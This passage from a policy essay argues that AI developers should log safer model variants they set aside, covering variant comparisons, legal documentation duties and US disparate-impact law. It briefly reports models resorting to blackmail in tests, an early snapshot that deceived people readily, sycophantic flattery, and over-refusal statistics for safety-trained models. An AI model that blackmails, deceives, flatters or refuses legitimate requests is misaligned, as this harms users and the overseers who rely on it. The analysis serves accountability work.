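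The researchers also ran a separate, broader automated audit. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, whereas the model trained on advice did best overall. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. That comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differed in other ways.

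The advice format explained only part of the effect. Claude had also rewritten the sample answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that step misbehaviour was 19%. The researchers also trained a model without demonstrations of the tested behaviour, using documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

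This evidence comes from one company, mostly from its smaller models, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. But it shows how a shelved alternative could look much safer than it is. If Anthropic had shelved the variant that scored 3%, a critic could say that the company had cut misbehaviour from 22% to 3% and discarded the improvement, even though the audit suggests that users would have gained little from it. A developer could also deliberately make a variant look safer by training it on whatever test a regulator used. The record should therefore state what each variant was trained on, and developers should keep some tests that nobody trains for.

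### Safer in one way, worse in another

Safety training often makes a model refuse legitimate requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, compared several training methods on a small reasoning model. They measured how often each version responded safely to harmful prompts, and how often it refused harmless ones written to sound suspicious:

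| Version | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52% | 5% |
| SafeChain | 59% | 2% |
| STAR-1 | 94% | 35% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97% | 65% |
| SAVeR2 | 99% | 48% |
| SAVeR2 with harmless examples added | 96% | 22% |

Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than this, since most of their questions don't sound suspicious. Choosing between the last version and STAR-1 is still easy, because the last version is better in both columns. A developer that had both and released STAR-1 would need a reason that isn't in the table. Choosing between the last version and SafeChain is harder, because the last version is much safer but SafeChain refuses far fewer harmless questions.

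A single combined score isn't enough to decide which model is better. Sun and colleagues combine safety with the share of harmless prompts answered, using a harmonic mean, an average that is pulled down by a low score on either. The original model gets 67 and RealSafe-R1 gets 51, although the original responds unsafely to nearly half of the harmful prompts and RealSafe-R1 to only 3%. That ranking might suit a homework helper, but it would be absurd for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

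The balance also depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose variant B from the earlier example refuses 5% of legitimate requests and A refuses 2%, and one request in a thousand is harmful. If the test results hold in real use, B prevents about 8 harmful replies per million requests and refuses about 30,000 more legitimate ones. Many developers would keep A if those 8 replies would have helped people commit fraud, but the extra refusals seem justified if the replies would have helped people make a nerve agent. Some refusals also do harm, such as refusing to tell someone what to do about an overdose.

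A developer should record the measured effects of such a variant, not just label it "safer" or "rejected". A useful entry for B would include the 0.8-point drop in harmful replies, with its interval of 0.25 to 1.35, and the 3-point rise in refusals of legitimate requests, with an interval for that too. It would also describe the prompts, estimate how often each kind of request occurs in real use, and note whether anyone tried to reduce the refusals, since they may be avoidable. When Sun and colleagues added harmless examples to their training data, refusals fell from 48% to 22%, and safe responses fell by only three points.

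### What the safer variant costs

Besides refusing requests, a model can become less useful by losing capability. Researchers call the capability lost through safety training the "safety tax". Sun and colleagues define it as the original model's score on reasoning tasks minus the safety-trained model's score, or zero if the score did not fall. They write that their method "effectively" eliminates the tax. On their small model, the average over five tests fell by only 0.7 points, from 65.5 to 64.8, compared with 4 points for STAR-1. But the model's score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which would matter more to a developer of a coding assistant than the average.

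Estimates of capability loss need error bars, just as estimates of safety gains do. Once a developer has set the largest loss it will accept, it should show that the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that limit, because a test that finds no loss may have been too small to detect one.

Computing time is easier to measure than lost capability. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with about 1% extra text about AIs behaving well. On questions unrelated to the added text, the share of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. Average scores across seven capability tests fell by at most 4 points. Each training run used about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100s, a widely used AI chip. However, adding the text only in the final tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer that has the idea late may not need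 to start again.

Delay is the extra time before release, including time for retesting. If other work would hold up the release anyway, a week of safety training may cause no delay. Some variants also cost more to run, for instance because they reason longer before each answer. For a popular product, that running cost can matter more than the one-off cost of training.

### Signs of a bad comparison

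A developer can easily bias a comparison toward the variant it released by choosing the test after seeing the results, and a critic can do the same for a rejected variant. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar practice in which companies select models instead of tests, trying many variants privately and publishing only the best. Dated records make both practices harder because they show when the developer chose its tests and how many variants it tried.

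A safety score is also suspect when nothing else was measured. A model that refuses every request gives no harmful replies, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines harmful answers and needless refusals together.

Developers sometimes reject a safer variant because it "would hurt performance" or "would take too long". Either may be true, but developers should check, because the results above range from almost no loss of capability to a model that refuses most suspicious-sounding questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on such trade-offs, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. A developer that rejected a variant for such reasons should be able to support that decision with test scores, the computing bill or the revised schedule.

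## Recording set-aside alternatives and deciding who sees the record

A developer that has compared two variants well still has to keep the results in a form that an outsider can check years later. Scores alone aren't enough, because after something goes wrong, people mostly argue about who chose the riskier version, what they knew at the time and why they chose it.

Much of the advice on AI records covers only part of what developers should record about the alternatives they set aside. *AI System Documentation*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, relays a suggestion that companies using AI record "what changes were made between development and deployment". Such a log would show that a safeguard was removed before launch, but not why. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further, calling for the next version of NIST's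 voluntary risk management framework to require "transparent documentation of risk trade-off decisions and their rationale".

### What an entry should hold

Here is a hypothetical entry for variant B from the earlier worked example, assuming the developer released variant A.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alternative | Variant B: the same model as A, with extra fine-tuning on 40,000 examples of safe replies, none taken from the test |
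| Safety test | 2,000 prompts that invite harmful replies. A gave 24 harmful replies and B gave 8, a difference of 0.8 points (95% interval 0.25 to 1.35) |
| Number of comparisons | B was the best of 20 variants. Its p-value of 0.0045 misses the corrected threshold of 0.0025 |
| Retest | 2,000 new prompts. A gave 23 harmful replies and B gave 10, a difference of 0.65 points (0.09 to 1.21) |
| Refusals | 1,000 legitimate prompts. A refused 20 and B refused 50, a difference of 3 points (1.4 to 4.6) |
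| Other costs | No delay, and no measurable loss in mathematics or coding |
| Decision | Release A and keep B's training data for the next update |
| Reason | If one request in a thousand is harmful, B prevents about 7 harmful replies per million requests and refuses about 30,000 more legitimate ones |
| Not tried | Adding harmless examples to reduce the refusals (estimated time: one week) |
| Disagreement | The lead tester preferred B, because 9 of A's 24 harmful replies gave usable instructions for fraud |
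| Decided by | The head of product, after meeting the lead tester and the head of safety (all named) |
| Date | 14 May, six days before release |

The reason includes the assumption behind it, so a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation. If one request in a hundred is harmful, for example, B prevents about 65 harmful replies per million, and the case for A looks weaker.

Developers would probably be most tempted to omit the "not tried" row. It shows that the developer gave up a safer model when a week's work might have removed the main objection to it. That may have been a poor decision even if every number in the entry is right. The disagreement row records testers' impressions, like those before the GPT-4o update, without presenting them as measurements.

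### What to log

No developer could write such an entry for each of the 380 checkpoints in the K2-Horizon release, and nobody would read them all. But if developers were allowed to log only what they considered important, they could leave out the embarrassing cases.

A workable rule would have two levels. Testing software would automatically save a short line for every variant or setting that goes through a safety test, with its identifier, training data, scores and date. The developer would also have to write a full entry for any alternative it rejected that it could realistically have released and that looked safer than the released version. An alternative would count as realistic if it met the developer's own minimum capability scores or if someone had proposed releasing it. It would count as looking safer if it beat the released version on some safety measure by at least the minimum meaningful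 difference the developer had set in advance, or if a tester had recommended it in writing on safety grounds.

This threshold doesn't require statistical significance, because if it did, a developer could avoid writing entries by running tests too small to establish anything. As a result, some entries will record only luck. Suppose twenty variants are exactly as safe as A and the developer has set the smallest important difference at half a percentage point. On 2,000 prompts, each variant has roughly an 8% chance of looking at least that much safer, so one or two would need an entry. With 380 checkpoints, the number would be about 30. But most checkpoints would be excluded because they were never fit for release, and one entry could cover several neighbouring checkpoints from the same run. A single entry with a graph could also cover all the thresholds the developer tried for a filter.

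A developer could still escape the rule by setting its capability minimum just above the score of a safer variant it doesn't want to adopt. It should therefore fix both the capability minimum and the safety limit before testing starts, and a regulator could set the safety limit for the most serious harms.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or borrowers. *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's website, lists the required contents. They include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

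This comes close to requiring companies to record set-aside alternatives. A company that chose a more accurate but less fair hiring model would struggle to explain that trade-off fully without mentioning the fairer model. But the text refers to solutions *adopted*, so the company might write only that it had balanced accuracy against fairness. It could also argue that a rejected model was never part of the system and that its test logs don't count. Nobody has to comply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

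The EU AI Act lists the documentation required for general-purpose models, including large language models, separately in *Annex XI*. This list repeats the words about design choices and rationale but leaves out the trade-offs and the signed test reports. Under the annexes, the maker of a CV-screening tool will therefore have to document trade-offs that the developer of the underlying language model need not. For models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, Annex XI adds "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results". These duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

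Developers can meet the duties by following the voluntary EU Code of Practice. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a "Decision rationale" field for "how and why key design choices were made in model training". The recommended length is 200 words, half the length recommended for describing how a developer detects unsuitable data. Explaining the main training method in 200 words leaves little room to say why the developer rejected any particular variant.

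The code's safety and security chapter, for models with systemic risk, is more demanding. Developers that sign it commit to giving the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a report on each model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. In it they explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed, and they compare test scores "across the model versions". The chapter defines a model by its most advanced versions, variants of these with few or no safeguards, and its widely used versions, so the report covers dangerous versions but could easily leave out a safer one that nobody used. The report also has to describe "all safety mitigations implemented", which excludes those the developer dropped.

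A later commitment in the chapter comes closest to covering set-aside alternatives. It requires developers to keep track of "key decisions that form part of their systemic risk assessment and mitigation". Rejecting a tested safeguard against bioweapons misuse would surely count. But developers need not keep this information in one place and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request", so an official might receive an explanation assembled years after the decision. The code's ten-year retention period appears to cover the descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, but not these decisions.

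It is less clear whether the code would cover a case like GPT-4o. Developers must draw on examples that include public mental health when they identify systemic risks, so severe flattery could qualify. But the developer makes that judgement first, and a developer that did not consider flattery a systemic risk would have no reason to record its decisions about it.

### What California and New York require

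The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" and of their results. They must also publish a general framework that describes, among other things, how they review the "adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy".

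The law does not require a developer to record or disclose an alternative it set aside. The published assessments concern the model the developer releases. The law also covers only risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it does not cover a decision to shelve a chatbot that flatters users less.

The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk, or about how the developer manages it, might still matter. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company that tested a better safeguard and then told the public none was available could be in breach, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that never mentioned alternatives would run much less legal risk.

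New York nearly imposed a stronger duty. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first introduced in the state Senate, would have required developers to record "the specific tests and test results used in any assessment of the frontier model". The records would have needed "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and developers would have had to keep them for five years after the model went out of use. The National Law Review reported that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 still included this duty.

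Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but objected to its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had agreed on changes, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Its transparency and reporting sections do not require developers to record tests.

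The lost duty would have helped outsiders check a developer's measurements. It probably wouldn't have revealed variant B, since it covered assessments of "the frontier model" and didn't require developers to give reasons. New York's financial services department can now write detailed rules under the act, and large developers must file a statement with whatever information the department's new AI office requires. The items the act lists for this statement concern ownership and contact details, so a rule requiring a log of rejected variants might face a legal challenge.

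### Design files in other industries

Makers of medical devices have kept more systematic records for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long required a design history file for each type of device, showing that the maker had followed its design plan and recording the date and participants of each formal design review. Since 2 February 2026 the FDA's rules have followed an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires a similar "design and development file".

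A companion standard on risk, ISO 14971, tells device makers to consider a safer design first, then protective features such as alarms, and only then warnings. If a maker concludes that it can't practicably reduce a risk further, it must weigh the remaining risk against the device's benefits. Requiring AI developers to consider their options in a similar order would make it harder for them to turn to a usage policy first. But the standard requires makers to record the measures they select, so rejected measures may go largely unrecorded. US hiring guidelines from 1978 came closer to requiring a record of rejected options, by asking employers to document the alternatives they had investigated.

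The FDA's design rules did not cover early concept and feasibility work. Such work is harder to separate from product development in AI, because an experiment can produce a model good enough to release. Basing the duty to record a variant on whether the developer could have released it therefore works better than basing it on the stage of the project.

Comparable rules require makers of aviation software to document and trace their work throughout a program's life. Kierans and colleagues argue that these rules encouraged innovation by making liability less uncertain. That is plausible, but aircraft software changes far less often than a chatbot, so the same paperwork would slow an AI developer more.

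### What system cards describe

For several years, system cards have described earlier versions of models. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 (2023) compared answers from an early version with those from the launched version. Its card for the reasoning model o1 (2024) identified which tests OpenAI ran on a near-final checkpoint and which it ran on the released model.

Anthropic was more candid in its card for Claude Opus 4 (2025). Early snapshots of the model were too willing to follow harmful system prompts, and Anthropic traced this partly to a training dataset it had accidentally left out. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic reported that it had largely fixed these problems before launch.

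In all these examples, the earlier version was worse than the one the company released, or at least no safer. A developer can report such a version fairly comfortably because it can show an improvement. A set-aside alternative is more awkward to report because the developer has to explain why it gave up a safer result. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was also easier to announce, since the company kept the safer model and dropped the riskier one.

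Research papers tend to reveal more about alternatives. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) plotted how different mixes of safety data affected harmful answers and needless refusals. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* compared several kinds of safety training, including some that worked poorly. Developers can name the better method in such papers without embarrassment because the papers mostly study older models or address general questions. They seldom explain a decision about a particular product.

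Risk reports are longer documents that argue that a model's risks are acceptable. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, together with a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such reports focus on the models a company uses or sells. A safer variant that was never released doesn't naturally belong in one, because the released model's risk can be acceptable even when a lower risk was possible.

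### Who should see the record

Full publication would give competitors more information than most safety reports do. A log of set-aside alternatives shows what a company tried and what failed, and US trade secret law can protect such "negative know-how" because a rival that obtains it can skip the failures. Publication could also help attackers. The entry for B is harmless, but the files behind it contain prompts that produced harmful replies from A, the model in use. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) warn in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, that evaluation results can help malicious actors as well as customers. The draft covers a model's architecture and parameters but not the filters around it, so documentation that follows it would omit some of the cheapest alternatives.

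These are good reasons to withhold details, but not everything. A company could publish the number of full entries and the main reason for each decision. For example, it might say it set aside four variants that tested safer, three because they refused too many legitimate requests and one because it cost more to run. Journalists and customers couldn't verify this, but they would know what to ask. California's law already allows developers to black out trade secrets and security information in the documents they publish, if they explain the omissions as far as possible and keep the full text for five years.

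A regulator can see more of the record because it can keep the information confidential. California's emergency services office, Cal OES, runs a confidential channel for incident reports and for summaries of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. State law exempts both from public records requests. The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets. The *Transparency Chapter* of the EU Code of Practice lets authorities request only the items on its documentation form that are "strictly necessary" for their work. An official who doesn't know that a set-aside alternative exists would find it hard to explain why seeing its entry was necessary. A regulator should therefore receive the list of entries automatically and choose which ones to read.

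An outside evaluator can retest A and B, which few regulators have the staff to do. It might find that the developer's grader missed harmful replies or that the developer trained B on prompts similar to those in the test. But the evaluator usually depends on the developer for access and may hope to be hired again. To limit this problem, the EU code defines independent evaluators as free from the developer's control and lets them keep "control over the publication of their findings". Evaluators also have no special authority to decide whether 7 fewer harmful replies are worth 30,000 more refusals.

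Courts have the strongest powers to obtain evidence. A judge can order a company to hand over its files, put trade secrets under seal, and have the head of product questioned under oath. The EU's new product liability directive also provides for orders to disclose evidence. A court is therefore best placed to find out whether a company's stated reason for setting aside an alternative was the real one. But courts act last, because they must wait for someone to sue, usually after the harm, when hindsight bias is strongest.

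It makes sense to give the regulator the list of set-aside alternatives, publish the totals, and let an evaluator test a sample of the entries. The court can have the full record if a case arises. This depends on the list being complete, and usually only employees would know if it wasn't.

### Employees who report a missing record

California's law protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and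 update the person who made the report each month on the investigation.

Someone who revealed that a company had shelved a chatbot that flattered users less would usually fall outside this protection, because neither the danger nor any breach would qualify. General whistleblower laws might help if the company had broken another law. The protection's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. The EU code is weaker than a legal ban on retaliation, since it lists not retaliating against people who inform the authorities only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

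A dispute at OpenAI shows why the choice of recipient matters. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

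Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control what information it shares, but safety researchers can't help an evaluator without discussing sensitive results. Written rules on what an evaluator may see, agreed before testing begins, would make such disputes rarer and easier to judge. Those rules should let the evaluator ask any tester whether the record of set-aside alternatives is missing an entry.

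### How records fail

The hardest failure to detect is a record whose reasons were written after the decision. Suppose the head of product rejected B because users preferred A in a trial. A year later, after a fraud case, the company writes in its file that it rejected B because of B's refusals. Every number in the file is correct, because the refusals did happen, but they weren't the reason. The EU code requires developers to protect their documentation "from unintended alterations" and keep its earlier versions, which helps only if someone recorded the real reason at the start. A developer could also give the regulator a hash of each entry before release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any edit to the file changes the code. The regulator could later confirm that the entry was unchanged without having held a copy.

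People can also avoid a record by making decisions on a short call, which leaves no trace except a calendar invitation. Banning such calls would be pointless, but the developer can refuse to release a model until a named person has signed an entry for every alternative above the logging threshold. A missing entry then becomes a breach, which an auditor can find by comparing the entries with the automatic test log.

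Some companies routinely copy lawyers into ordinary discussions so they can later claim the messages are confidential legal advice. The US Justice Department accused Google of this in its search monopoly case, citing training that taught employees to add a lawyer and a request for advice to sensitive emails. Developers need private legal advice, including on whether releasing A is lawful, but test scores and the product team's reasons belong in a separate document that doesn't depend on that advice.

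A complete record can also be so large that important results are hard to find. If a developer ran 30 tests on each of 380 checkpoints, it would have 11,400 results, and B's could be anywhere among them. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance had coexisted with "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". An auditor can check for this by giving the log to an engineer who didn't work on the model and asking for the strongest case against releasing A. If the engineer can't find B within an afternoon, the developer should have to reorganise the log.

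## Judging a refusal under employment law

A complete record can show that a developer rejected a safer variant, but not that the rejection was wrong. US employment law has dealt with a similar problem for half a century through disparate impact claims, which can depend on whether an employer refused to adopt a less harmful practice. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

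### The three steps

Disparate impact claims began with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which King and Wang recount in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* (2023). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for every department except labour, which was the worst paid and the only one with Black employees. The lower courts found no discriminatory motive, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because the requirements kept out far more Black people than white people and had no real connection to doing the jobs well. In an earlier case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

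In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court added a step. Even if an employer proves that its test is related to the job, a worker can show that another method would also serve the employer's legitimate interests without a similar racial effect. The Court treated such a showing as evidence that the employer was using its test as a "pretext" for discrimination.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made these claims harder to win. Workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. If the employer produced some evidence of a business reason, the workers also had to prove that the reason was inadequate. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed the second requirement by making the employer prove that a practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The Act also wrote into the statute that an employer is liable if a worker demonstrates an alternative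 and the employer "refuses to adopt such alternative employment practice" (quoted in *Anderson v. Westinghouse Savannah River Co.*).

Hiring models A and B from the earlier example illustrate the steps. Suppose their selection rates held across thousands of applicants. First, a rejected woman shows that A selects 80% of men and 40% of women. The employer then shows that A predicts who will do the job well. If the woman then shows that B is equally accurate and selects 60% of each group, and that the employer refuses to use it, the employer loses even though A is a useful model.

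*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer may do to avoid such a claim. New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself intentional discrimination, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose one. The Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly. An employer that compares A and B before using either therefore takes less legal risk than one that switches after seeing who got the jobs.

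### When an employer "refuses"

Title VII does not define "refuses". The fullest discussion is in the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016). From 1999 to 2006, the Boston Police Department tested people's hair for drugs. More than 99% of white people and more than 98% of Black people passed. The gap was small but, across thousands of tests, too large to be due to chance. Ten Black people who had tested positive for cocaine sued. Their experts testified that hair can pick up cocaine from a person's surroundings, and that Black hair is more likely to do so, especially after some cosmetic treatments. The plaintiffs proposed following each positive hair test with a series of random urine tests, and disciplining only people who failed a urine test.

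The judges saw several possible meanings of "refuses". It could mean that the employer knew the alternative would meet its needs and do less harm. It could also mean only that the employer knew the option existed, that someone had specifically proposed it, or that it was available and the employer didn't use it. The judges objected to the first reading because it would in effect require proof of intentional discrimination, which a disparate impact claim doesn't require. They didn't choose among the others because neither side had argued the point. By default, they followed earlier decisions in which plaintiffs had to identify a workable alternative and "give the employer an opportunity to adopt it".

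In 2003 the plaintiffs' expert described the urine-test option in an affidavit that the city's lawyers received. A jury could find that the department refused this option by continuing to use the hair test alone. Therefore, only the plaintiffs whom the department selected for discipline after the affidavit could go to trial on this step.

An option can also be too undeveloped for an employer to have refused it. In the Seventh Circuit's *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006), Black and Hispanic police officers challenged promotions to sergeant that the city had based on an exam. They argued that the city should have made 30% of the promotions on merit, meaning job performance as rated by supervisors. A city task force had recommended this for future promotions on 16 January 1997, five weeks before the disputed promotions, and the city adopted it in 1998. The majority accepted that an employer's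 later practice can help prove that an option was available earlier. But in February 1997 the city had no tested way to rate candidates for sergeant, and it took about nineteen months to turn the recommendation into a working system. The officers lost because they had no evidence that the city could have done so in time for the disputed promotions.

Judge Williams dissented because she thought a jury should decide whether Chicago had moved fast enough on merit promotions for sergeants. The city had once made merit promotions for lieutenants eight days after a similar recommendation. She warned that accepting a defendant's own estimate of the time it needs "invites abuse by defendants acting in bad faith". The majority agreed with her that an employer can't make an option unavailable just by leaving its inquiry unfinished, but it still required the officers to prove that the option could have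 been ready. An AI developer could exploit a rule like that by stopping work on a promising safeguard before it is usable. In the sample log entry for variant B, the developer estimated that reducing the needless refusals would take a week. Under that rule, someone suing over variant A would have to prove that the week's work would have succeeded.

A plaintiff who identifies no alternative loses. In the Fourth Circuit's *Bomar v. Board of Education of Harford County* (2026), a Maryland school district that was cutting staff made all its assistant principals reapply under a new procedure, and four Black women over forty lost their posts. The judges assumed that the procedure had a disparate impact, but the claim still failed because the women put forward no alternative that would have served the district's needs. Other methods existed, since the superintendent had discussed the district's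 previous procedures for staff cuts before designing the new one. The decision is not binding precedent, but it shows how much this step depends on what the plaintiff can find and present.

### How good and how cheap the alternative must be

Courts use slightly different words to describe how good an alternative must be. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court required an alternative that "serves the employer's legitimate needs". The Seventh Circuit required "substantially equal validity", which in Chicago meant that the last officer promoted on merit had to be roughly as qualified as the lowest-scoring officer promoted by exam. *Wards Cove* required the alternative to be "equally effective", taking cost and other burdens into account.

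The 1991 Act requires courts to define an alternative practice by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. This appears to reject the stricter wording, but courts still use the point about cost, which came from a 1988 opinion that four justices joined in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank*.

The Boston case shows how cost can decide the matter. Replacing hair tests with urine tests for everyone might have been prohibitively expensive, because urine reveals cocaine use only from the last two days or so, whereas hair can reveal use from up to the last ninety. But a jury could find that adding urine tests only for the few people who failed the hair test would make no material difference in cost, because the department already gave urine tests to officers who admitted drug use and went through rehabilitation.

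### How rarely plaintiffs win

King and Wang found only a handful of cases reaching the third step in nearly sixty years of Title VII, and none in which the plaintiff ultimately won on it. In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin*, applicants suggested a multiple-choice exam or shorter essay questions, but the court wanted data and dismissed the suggestions as bare assertions. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles*, the county had surveyed the exams of more than 100 cities and counties, and the court accepted saving money as a legitimate need. In *Zamlen v. City of Cleveland*, women applying to be firefighters asked for a different scoring system. The highest-scoring woman ranked 334th for about forty jobs, so the court doubted that new scoring would help.

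This search by two lawyers was not a systematic count, and it could not capture cases that employers settled because they feared losing. King and Wang work for Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers, though they were arguing that the provision had failed workers. Like the supporters of a duty to search for alternatives, they blamed the failure on applicants' lack of data and money, and concluded that employers and AI developers should lead the search instead. A developer's log of the alternatives it set aside would remove much of the plaintiff's difficulty, since the defendant would already have built and measured the alternative.

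### The 1978 guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978, are the closest US precedent for a duty to record rejected alternatives. Under the Guidelines, as quoted in *Price v. City of Chicago*, an employer choosing between two "substantially equally valid" methods "should use the procedure which has been demonstrated to have the lesser adverse impact".

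Under the same section, 29 CFR 1607.3, an employer that has to validate a test because of its adverse impact should also investigate suitable alternatives. If someone shows the employer another method, with evidence that it works and has less adverse impact, the employer should investigate that too. Under section 1607.15, the employer should record which alternatives it investigated, the evidence of their impact, how it investigated them, what it found and what it concluded. The guidelines class this information as "essential".

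An AI developer under similar rules would have to search for safer variants, keep records, and adopt the safer variant when two were about equally good. But the guidelines call for an investigation only where there is adverse impact, and courts don't have to follow them. In an earlier round of the Boston case, the First Circuit declined to apply an EEOC rule of thumb that treats very small gaps as unimportant. The guidelines also require a lot of paperwork, with 34 essential items for one common kind of validation study. A record of alternatives can be much shorter, since the sample entry for variant B had only twelve rows.

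The EEOC now wants to withdraw the guidelines. Its 2026 agenda included a final rule to rescind them and a separate proposal to end related recordkeeping, according to *The Big Ten* by the law firm Constangy. Another firm, Ogletree, noted that the agenda states the agency's plans and does not change the law. By late October the rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission had withdrawn its affirmative action guidelines in July. In October it voted to rescind guidance on job applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

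### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The legal argument for withdrawing the guidelines comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026). The office advises the rest of the executive branch on law, and the branch normally treats its opinions as binding. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the commission applied them, and the office answered that they were not.

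Its main reason is that employers who fear liability for a statistical gap will make decisions based on race to close it, as New Haven did. The Constitution generally bars the government from discriminating by race, and the office argued that the government can't pressure private employers into doing so either. It relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

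The office read each of the three steps in the employer's favour, though it did not call for striking down the statute. On its reading, disparate impact is only a way to detect hidden intent. Workers must prove that one specific practice caused the gap. The practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related. The alternative must work as well as the employer's practice, taking cost into account, and if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's judgement prevails.

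The concern about racial decision-making is reasonable, since it happened in *Ricci*. The reading of Title VII is harder to defend. The third step in the statute does not mention intent, and the First Circuit objected to one meaning of "refuses" because it would have brought intent back in. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court ruled for the workers despite a finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory motive. The office replied that this finding was doubtful, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Even so, the Court did not base its decision on a hidden motive. When the office summarised the third step, it also inserted "an equally effective" in square brackets before "alternative employment practice". Courts have used that phrase, but it is not in the statute.

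EEOC Commissioner Kotagal has defended collecting demographic data from employers for disparate impact purposes. Lucas cited the opinion in reply, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The critics of the new lending rule mainly object that Congress had accepted disparate impact. That objection is stronger for employment because the 1991 Act expressly provides for disparate impact claims.

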